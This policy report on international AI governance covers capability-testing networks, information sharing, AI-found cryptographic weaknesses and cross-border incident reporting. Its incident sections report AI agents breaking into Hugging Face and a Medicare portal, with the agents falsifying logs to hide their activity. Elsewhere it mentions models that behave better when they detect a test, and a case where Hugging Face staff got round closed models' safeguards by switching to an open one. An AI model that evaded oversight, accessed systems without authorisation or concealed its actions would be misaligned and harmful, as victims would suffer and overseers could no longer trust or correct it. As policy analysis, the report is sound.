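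| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran and scored them, so Kenya may not be able to repeat the test when a new model comes out. Canada did not run any models either, and it is a rich country, so lack of money does not fully explain this division of labour. The published accounts do not show whether the two countries wanted to run models and could not, or were content to leave it to others. Either way, the automated judges were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili, and the institutes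 best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

A different complaint is that there are too many groups like this one. Abhinandan Kumar, writing for the Lowy Institute, argues that small coalitions have multiplied until governments attend more meetings and sign more statements without achieving much more. He adds that a group works only as well as the relations between its members, and a group of four has six such relationships. By the same count, the Network's ten members have 45. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, is more hopeful about small groups in which each country supplies something the others need. Liu has supply chains in mind, and the idea only partly fits the Network.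 Kenya's Kiswahili speakers and Singapore's software are useful to the Americans, but the Americans need them much less than the other members need access to American models.

Finlay (2026) agrees in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that efforts such as the International AI Safety Report have mostly been run in isolation. But Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to strengthen the Network and link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first assessment in July 2026. The overlap does not seem to be the Network's main problem, since no other group of governments is known to run joint tests of this kind.

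A more serious problem is that members can drop out without notice. The United States was the first chair and helped lead the pilot, but it had only a minor recorded role in the second exercise and skipped the third. It faced no obvious consequences and hosted the next meeting. This freedom made it easy for Washington to stay, but it also makes the US contribution hard to plan around.

### Adaptation or a retreat from safety

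According to the UK government, the members gave "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development as the reasons for the new name. The name also follows a change in American policy. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, also dropped "safety" from the name of a consortium of companies and universities, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST said it wanted to encourage innovation. NIST (2026) also said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

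The Network's stated aims have shifted too. In 2024 its members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "minimize harm". The guidance in NAAIMES (2026) describes outside evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption", and is meant to help businesses and governments assess how best to use AI. The Network has also published no joint tests since it was renamed, which suggests a retreat, although the last one came out five months before the renaming.

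On the other hand, the Network focused mostly on measurement from the start. The pilot's organisers said they were not looking for new safety results, and both later exercises put methods first. Safety also remains part of the work. Canada's post discusses how to handle dangerous test material, the members plan to focus next on the abilities of AI agents, and the renamed American consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though no government has said so publicly.

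The Network appears to have deliberately narrowed its public purpose, while changing the institutes' joint work less. Better measurement helps with safety because governments need test results they can trust in order to act sensibly. But the members now promise each other less about reducing risk than they did in 2024, when they promised little. A joint test of dangerous abilities in new agents, with American participation, would be good evidence that they have adapted rather than retreated.

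## Sharing information about what models can do

The Network's members agree on how to run a good test but have not settled which results they should share. That depends partly on the kind of information, because a single test produces several kinds, ranging from findings that are safe to publish to details that would help a rival build a more dangerous model.

### What a single test produces

In its April 2026 test, AISI found that Claude Mythos could complete the whole simulated network attack. A hospital can use this headline result to decide how quickly to improve its defences, while a criminal learns only that such a model exists. The detailed results of a test like this include the steps at which the model failed, its mistakes and a log of its commands. A competing developer could use these details to see what its own model lacks.

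To repeat the test, another institute needs the full method, which consists of the simulated network, the list of steps and the scoring rules. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that anyone trying to build a dangerous ability can also use a numerical test of it to measure their progress. The most sensitive part of a method is usually elicitation, the techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as well-chosen instructions, extra software tools and ways around the model's safeguards.

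Forecasts concern models that do not exist yet. AISI's estimate of how fast models' cyber abilities are growing becomes a forecast if extended into next year. Such a forecast contains no secrets about any particular model, though Thurnherr worried that forecasting a specific kind of misuse could give someone a motive to steal the model in question.

Test results are sensitive before a model's release, even though the institute may publish identical results a month later. A competitor could use them to adjust its own product, and a hostile state would learn about a new ability before most defenders did. A warning is also most valuable to a friendly state during this period, so the reasons to share and to withhold are both strongest then.

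### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr designed a framework in 2025 for the British and American institutes, which had much better access to frontier models than the rest of the Network. An official who is deciding whether to share something with the Network would go through three steps:

1. Decide whether sharing would do any good. It might help governments agree about risks, build trust or enable other institutes to do useful work.
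2. Ask whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive. The answer can be no, unclear or yes.
3. Ask whether a leak could advance research into stronger AI or harm national security, with the same three possible answers.

If sharing would help and both answers are no, the institute shares by default. If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, it decides case by case, according to its government's priorities. A yes to either question means that it should not share with the whole Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. For capability information, the framework gives these results:

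| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software |
| Decide case by case | Forecasts, early research findings, detailed test methods, test results once the model is out |
| Keep for trusted partners | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets |

AISI's testing software, Inspect, is easy to share. With it, other institutes can start testing without writing their own software. The British government developed it and gives it away, so no company loses a secret. A leak would do little harm, because the software runs tests but does not supply the knowledge needed to carry out an attack. The institutes used Inspect in the Network's 2024 pilot.

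The framework gives a different answer for test results on an unreleased model. In 2024 AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, before its release. Other institutes would have wanted the results, but so would Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic had given AISI access voluntarily. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, which rules out sharing with a wide group even if a leak would not have harmed national security. The framework still allows AISI to tell a trusted ally, and according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, it did pass the results to its American counterpart. The American institute got them this way because it did not yet have its own access agreement with Anthropic.

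Once the model was on sale, the same results would have moved to the middle group, because the company would have had less to lose. Thurnherr thought the decision should depend mainly on how much detail the institute wants to share.

The framework helps least with the middle group, because that group includes much of what other governments most want and the only rule for deciding is domestic priorities. Detailed test methods also fit poorly there. Thurnherr warned that a leak could help malicious people draw out the abilities the tests look for, which sounds more like a "yes" than an "unclear". Part of the problem is that the categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledged. A method for testing whether a model will help with fraud in Kiswahili and one for testing whether it can design a virus are both "detailed evaluation methods", but an institute could safely share the first with almost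 anyone.

The framework also relies on a clear distinction between released and unreleased models, which no longer held in 2026. The organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview while most governments could not, so an official applying the framework would have had to decide whether the model counted as released.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Bucknall and colleagues considered a harder version of the problem, in which the partner is a rival. Thurnherr was one of the authors, so the two works are not fully independent. They looked at joint research more than at the exchange of results, and assessed four areas:

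- **Verification mechanisms** are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and best practices.
- **Infrastructure** means shared computers and software for safety research.
- **Evaluations** are methods for testing what models can do and how safe they are.

They discussed each area in terms of the same four risks, without giving numerical scores. Their judgements were roughly these:

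| | Could it advance AI abilities everywhere? | Could it help the rival more? | Could it expose other secrets? | Could the rival use it to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides check only claims they already know about | Yes, if inspectors see hardware or security systems | Yes, through hidden back doors |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very little | Avoidable by choosing other topics | Not directly, but states can bend standards in their own favour |
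| Infrastructure | Possibly, though it may add little to what exists | Possibly, but partners would probably notice | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, especially through misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Not directly | Yes, if they share elicitation techniques | Yes for hacking, no for bias | Little for shared test questions, more for joint testing |

Verification carries some risks, but the study rated it as one of the two easier areas for cooperation because states can limit them. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory to photograph military sites, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the cameras would reveal. Similarly, a rival could confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data, which reveals much less than finding out what data the developer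 used. The study suggested developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, to make back doors harder to hide.

The study deliberately left out the benefits of each area, which differ for capability information. Protocols mostly record common knowledge, so a government that helps to write one will learn little about what its rival's models can do. It would learn more from joint evaluations, one of the two harder areas.

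Rivals could still work together on testing that doesn't touch on hacking or weapons, such as studying how often models produce false or biased content, or how to tell whether a model has seen the test questions during training. Scientists already do a good deal of this. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Some knowledge of how to test models will therefore pass between the two countries whatever their governments decide.

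### Why silence reveals so little

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their products will tend to reveal it even when no law requires them to, because buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide.

For example, suppose that each state's best model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each state knows its own score, can prove it at no cost and wants others to think its model is safe. If no state discloses its score, the others will assume it is 50, the average, so every state above 50 gains by disclosing. Once those states have disclosed, the others will assume that a silent state scores 25, so every state above 25 gains by disclosing too. This continues until every state has a reason to disclose except one with a score of 0.

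If AI worked like this, governments would hardly need agreements on sharing. In practice they disclose little, because AI breaks several of the assumptions.

The most important condition for sharing this information is that states can prove their claims. A developer's own figures are weak evidence, as CAISI found when it retested DeepSeek's model. If a state whose model scores 20 can claim 80 and nobody can check, other states will discount every such claim, and a state whose model does score 80 gains little by announcing it. A model that behaves better when it detects a test makes the problem worse, because even an honest government may then report too high a score.

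Disclosure also has drawbacks, because it may reveal a test method or annoy the company that supplied the model. Economists worked out the effect of such drawbacks in the early 1980s. If they are equivalent to losing 10 points, a state discloses only if its score minus 10 is higher than the average score of the silent group. When every state below a cutoff *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2 and the cutoff is 20. If the drawbacks are equivalent to losing 30 points, the cutoff rises to 60. Many states with respectable models would then stay silent, and outsiders could not tell those models from dangerous ones.

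Outsiders also cannot tell whether a silent government knows anything. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose there is only an even chance that a government has tested its best model. Governments that have not tested must stay silent, and their models score 50 on average. A government with a poor result can hide among them, so it will disclose only a score above about 41. Governments may well lack results on AI, because companies hold most of them and some institutes run few tests. Britain's policy of giving no running commentary on testing has a similar effect, because if a government never comments, other states learn nothing from its silence about a particular model.

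Finally, the theory assumes everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A very capable hacking model may deter an enemy, impress an ally and frighten the public, so a government may want different audiences to believe different things about it.

Governments could bring some of these assumptions closer to reality. Tests that outsiders can repeat would make claims easier to check, and a legal duty to test would make it harder for developers to say they don't know what their models can do. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty on the developers of the most capable models, but the results go to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. Other governments mostly can't draw conclusions from a company's silence as the AI Office can.

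### When proof makes a state vulnerable

Proving a claim can also be dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is keeping its promises, but the same monitoring may help an enemy attack it. If catching a cheat would take more monitoring than the state can safely accept, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

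One of their cases was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons had to visit sites also important to the security of Saddam Hussein's government. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even though it had already destroyed most of the weapons they were looking for. Other countries took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, those countries were right to be suspicious, but they underestimated how risky it would have been for Iraq to be open.

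The same trade-off would arise if China wanted proof that an American model could not attack power stations. Chinese testers would need to run the model, preferably with its safeguards off, and would learn a great deal about its other abilities. They could also train their own model on its answers. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might likewise learn which chips it used and how to sabotage them.

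A technical fix would have to reduce what inspectors learn without making cheating easier. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure test environments that keep the test data private. With such a system, China might test an American model without showing the Americans the test questions or receiving the model. Both governments would still have to trust the system, and the United States might want to hide the score itself.

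The trade-off is less severe for information that a state offers without proof. A state can warn others that models have gained a new capability without an inspection. But a rival has little reason to believe an unverified reassurance, so states can probably exchange warnings long before they can exchange reassurances.

### Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer

Even accurate information about a rival might do harm. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of a race to build powerful AI, in which teams can neglect safety to move faster. In the model, the danger increased as teams learned more about each other's abilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and concluded that knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer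 or more dangerous, depending on the conditions.

As a simplified example, suppose two states are racing to develop AI, and each can gain at most three months by cutting corners on safety. If both know that the leader is eight months ahead, the follower can't catch up this way, so the leader has no need to cut corners either. If they know the gap is only two months, both will feel pressure to take risks because doing so could change who wins. If neither knows the gap, each may cut a few corners just in case. Publishing the gap would therefore reduce risk-taking when the gap is large but increase it when the gap is small.

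On this reasoning, the race would be more dangerous if both governments believed DeepSeek's two-month estimate of the gap than if they believed CAISI's eight-month one. The leading country might sensibly publish evidence of a large lead and keep quiet about a small one. But if it did so regularly, its rival would learn to treat silence as a sign that the race was close.

The example leaves out factors that could easily reverse the result. A follower that learns it is far behind may steal a model or spend more to catch up, instead of relaxing. Information about danger may also have a different effect from information about who is ahead. If a test shows that both countries' models deceive their developers, each government has a reason to slow down, whatever the gap between them. The case for sharing that kind of result with a rival is therefore much stronger than for sharing a ranking of the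 two countries' models.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank payments, passwords and private messages. Such a finding shows what a model can do, but it may also be a method of attack. These weaknesses are much harder to fix than most software flaws. A company can often fix a browser in days, but governments and companies need years to replace an encryption method on all their systems.

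Anthropic published its first findings openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk.

Anthropic was more careful with four papers on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards, which are "post-quantum", meaning designed to resist future quantum computers. It showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing the papers on 30 November. The most prominent result, a new quantum attack, posed no practical danger. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography,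 says NCSC*, explained that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations.

News of the papers got out anyway. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a coded fingerprint of one paper's title, and someone decoded it by the next morning. Rumours had already spread that AI had broken the encryption the internet depends on. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, wished that people had waited for the disclosure. But they knew that Anthropic was holding something back and assumed the worst, much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. They were wrong, because Anthropic was staying silent to let experts check the work.

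**The findings that remain secret** are more serious. On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

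The two companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, and have restricted access to the findings. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

Defensive measures may still provide clues about weaknesses, because an attacker can watch which methods well-informed defenders abandon first. The NSA told operators of classified networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common method based on elliptic curves. These changes don't prove where the weaknesses are.

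### Whether other states were told

The companies' statement mentions no government except the American one. Britain evidently knew something by 3 December. That day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters about a new and "valid" discovery concerning algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The American announcement did not contain enough detail for anyone to judge whether the discovery was valid, so Whitehouse had probably seen more than the public had, or was relying on someone who had. Neither government has said when Britain learned of the discovery, or from whom.

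One possible route is the old intelligence alliance. Under the UKUSA agreement, GCHQ, the British agency that includes the NCSC, exchanges code-breaking results with the NSA. Another possible route is AISI's links with the two companies. There is no public sign that the EU, Japan or most other American partners learned the details, though they could have received them in secret. Soghoian's understanding in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) is that people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

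Thurnherr's framework would support most of this secrecy. The findings came from unreleased models, and a leak could harm security everywhere, so they should be shared with trusted partners at most. But the framework treats sharing mainly as a way to gain trust, agreement and capacity. It has no step for weighing the harm of withholding findings from a partner whose banks and ministries use the same cryptography.

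In this case governments could partly solve the problem by sharing the remedy without the reason for it. Any country can adopt post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the older methods, but it cannot then decide which systems to replace first or judge for itself how urgent the work is. Britain, which seems to know more than most, kept its existing timetable. The NCSC wants organisations to complete their highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031, and the whole move is due to finish in 2035.

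### Goldwasser and the NSA

The NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography before the rumours began. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to limit such work to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the NSA has not publicly explained the request and did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP's questions about it.

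The agencies' announcement of 2 December suggests a rationale. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they expect criminals and hostile states to obtain AI with these abilities, and want to strengthen the country's systems first. On this view, every new weakness is dangerous until organisations have replaced the affected systems, and each additional person who knows about it raises the risk of a leak. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, so later repairs would not protect those messages.

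Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, disagrees with slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination between the companies and security agencies, and accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosure while others prepare, but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without that interest would make the same argument. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the essay in their statement and appear to be continuing their tests.

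The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. In the 1970s IBM researchers working on the DES cipher found a powerful method of attack, strengthened the cipher against it and kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic cryptographers did not publish it until around 1990, about 15 years later, which gave defenders plenty of time.

AI has probably made such long-kept secrets rarer. If open-weight models catch up in cryptography about as quickly as they do in other cyber abilities, others might find these weaknesses during 2027, or somewhat later because OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models. The two companies expect to have replaced their own systems by about then, but many organisations following Britain's timetable will not have. Keeping the methods secret for a few months therefore seems well worth it. A long pause in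 research seems a worse choice, because American companies would stop finding weaknesses while their rivals kept looking.

Other governments have a further reason to be uneasy about the NSA's role, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American communications, and an unpublished weakness could help it break them. There is no evidence that it has used these findings this way. But foreign governments cannot check, and will find it hard to believe that the agency is withholding the details only for defensive reasons. Soghoian notes that many people who work on cryptography distrust the NSA, but credits it with providing the most useful technical information so far.

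The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which includes more than 20 cryptographers and assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, has urged AI companies to share what they tried, how much effort they spent and which systems resisted attack. A list of systems that held up would help every country choose replacements without revealing any method of attack. It could still hint at which systems are weak, because readers would look for well-known systems missing from it.

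## Reporting AI incidents to other states

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, even though Australia is a Five Eyes ally of the United States and the two countries' safety institutes belong to the same testing network.

### From the company to a foreign government

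An incident report normally goes through four steps, and it can stop at any of them.

1. The company notices what its system has done. This can fail if nobody is watching or if the system covers its tracks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.
2. The company tells its own government. It may have no duty to do so, and it may fear lawsuits, fines or lost customers.
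3. The government decides whether the event is serious enough to pass on. Without an agreed threshold, officials judge case by case, and the office that received the report may have no foreign counterpart to send it to.
4. The government notifies the other state, which responds. The warning may reach the wrong office, come too late or contain too little to act on.

If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, about 41% of reports would get through (0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41). A perfect hotline between capitals would improve only the last step, raising the figure to about 51%.

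A victim state can also discover the damage itself and ask the developer's government about it. It then needs an explanation more than a warning, because it may not be able to tell an accident from an attack.

### What companies must report at home

Few governments require AI developers to report incidents, and their definitions differ.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
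| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority such as the police |
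| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers | None | Nobody |
| China's cybersecurity rules | A fairly serious network incident, whether or not AI caused it | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Cyberspace regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure |

The EU's reporting duty applies to developers of models with systemic risk. The Act requires them to report without "undue delay", and a 2025 code of practice sets deadlines, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that do not sign.

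California's law took effect in January 2026 and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, which count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth doesn't require a victim and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests and lets California pass them to the federal government, but makes no provision for sending them abroad. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, takes effect in January 2027.

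Congress has considered several AI bills but has not passed a general duty to report AI incidents. A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents targets operators of critical infrastructure. Under that approach, if an AI agent attacked a power company, the company would have to report the attack but the agent's developer would not.

China's reporting deadlines are the shortest, but they concern networks in China, so they might not require a Chinese company to tell Beijing that its agent had damaged a foreign hospital. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding AI rules mostly apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. An escape during internal testing, which worries both the US and Chinese governments, could fall outside those rules. A government committee's safety framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments,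 but it is only guidance. Another Chinese rule, from 2021, forbids people to give details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A company that wanted to warn a foreign victim directly might have to leave out how the agent got in.

The OECD has tried to make reports from different countries comparable. It defines an AI incident by its harms, much as the EU does, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a hazard. Its common reporting framework of February 2025 has 29 criteria describing the event, the system and the harm, and seven of them are mandatory for anyone who uses the format. The framework is separate from the OECD's questionnaire on companies' safety practices. It gives governments a shared form, but it doesn't require them to fill it in, set a deadline or specify where to send it.

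### Who knew about the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins

In November 2026, Information Age reported that Australia's prime minister had called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. On that description, the breach falls below most of the thresholds in the table. Nobody died, and it was not a catastrophe of the kind that must be reported to California. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation apparently had not noticed the break-in. The three months of silence may therefore not have broken any AI reporting rule.

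Where the chain failed depends on when OpenAI found out about the breach. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. This suggests the company was going back through old records, in which case the Medicare warning probably failed at the first step. If OpenAI's staff saw the breach in June, they decided not to tell anyone, and a legal deadline could have prevented that.

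In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack early enough to fight it while it was under way. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, chief executive Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council that the team first tried closed American models, whose safeguards blocked their requests, and then used an open Chinese one. The evaluation group METR published an independent investigation in August, so other governments could read about the agents' behaviour by then at the latest. VOA gives no date on which either company told a government, so it is impossible to say how well the second and third steps worked.

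It is also unclear whether the break-in met any reporting threshold. The agents falsified logs, which seems to match the deception in California's definition, and the test they were in was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But a lawyer could argue that nothing they did materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's code fits better because it names cyberattacks and does not require an injury.

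California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state has every right to sue, and the case may well make companies more careful. But California also asks these companies for confidential incident reports, and after this suit the next one with something to report will ask its lawyers first.

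### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The idea of a regular dialogue came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China confirmed the plan that month, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), but the two sides did not formalise it until September.

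On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters about the American proposal for an alert system after meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described their meeting as the first dialogue on AI. On 26 September each government published a list of results from Xi Jinping's state visit.

The US and Chinese texts are nearly identical on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese list uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November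 2026" according to the fact sheet and in November according to China's list. Neither text defines an incident or mentions a threat to national security, which had been part of Bessent's proposal.

China's list also includes a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports this as a separate undertaking. The memorandum could still matter for AI, since a military that detects an attack by an AI agent may use the military line first.

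American officials wanted to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the day of his summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail.

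Expectations rose on 10 November, when Bessent said the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips.

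Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the public accounts of what they agreed on AI differ considerably.

- China's account has Xi calling for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- Trump announced the next day that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.
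- Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.

The White House had not released its own account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared that week. None of the three statements above mentions the incident channel or the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected, though the officials may have discussed both in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

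### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have not published a trigger for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. That would have covered Hugging Face, an American company, but not Australia's Medicare portal, since Australia is not a party. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks with AI, and quickly refer anything involving nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

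Triolo's trigger might generate messages every week in a year like 2026, when agents from several companies broke into outside systems. Chan's might generate none for years, and officials who have never used a channel may handle it badly when they need it.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This matters because the two governments have failed to make contact in past crises. In 1999, after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Lines existed in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States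 shot down a Chinese balloon.

Triolo thinks both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. US federal law does not require this, so a warning to Beijing about an American AI agent would depend on a company's goodwill or on California deciding to forward a report. China can more easily order its companies to report incidents, but its published rules do not clearly cover an agent's escape from a laboratory.

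A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how states can define which incidents they must report. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The promise was narrow, and both militaries already had strong reasons to know where their weapons were, whereas governments have no comparable inventory of AI agents.

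A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, argues that the Hugging Face break-in makes sustained communication more important. It also criticises China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose most of the items. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

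### When reporting pays

Suppose something has gone wrong and a government is deciding whether to tell another state. Reporting has a cost *c*, which includes embarrassment, claims for compensation and whatever the report reveals about the country's technology. If the government conceals the event, there is a chance *q* that others find out, and it then suffers an extra loss *L*, because other states trust it less and may assume the worst. Concealment costs *qL* on average, so the government does better by reporting when

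*qL* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/*L*.

With *c* = 10 and *L* = 50, it should report if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The damage from the incident itself does not appear in the formula unless reporting would reduce it.

Several rules can lower *c*. Suppose 4 of the 10 points come from publicity, 3 from legal liability and 3 from what the report reveals.

| Rules in place | *c* | *q* must exceed |
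|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% |
| Confidential reports | 6 | 12% |
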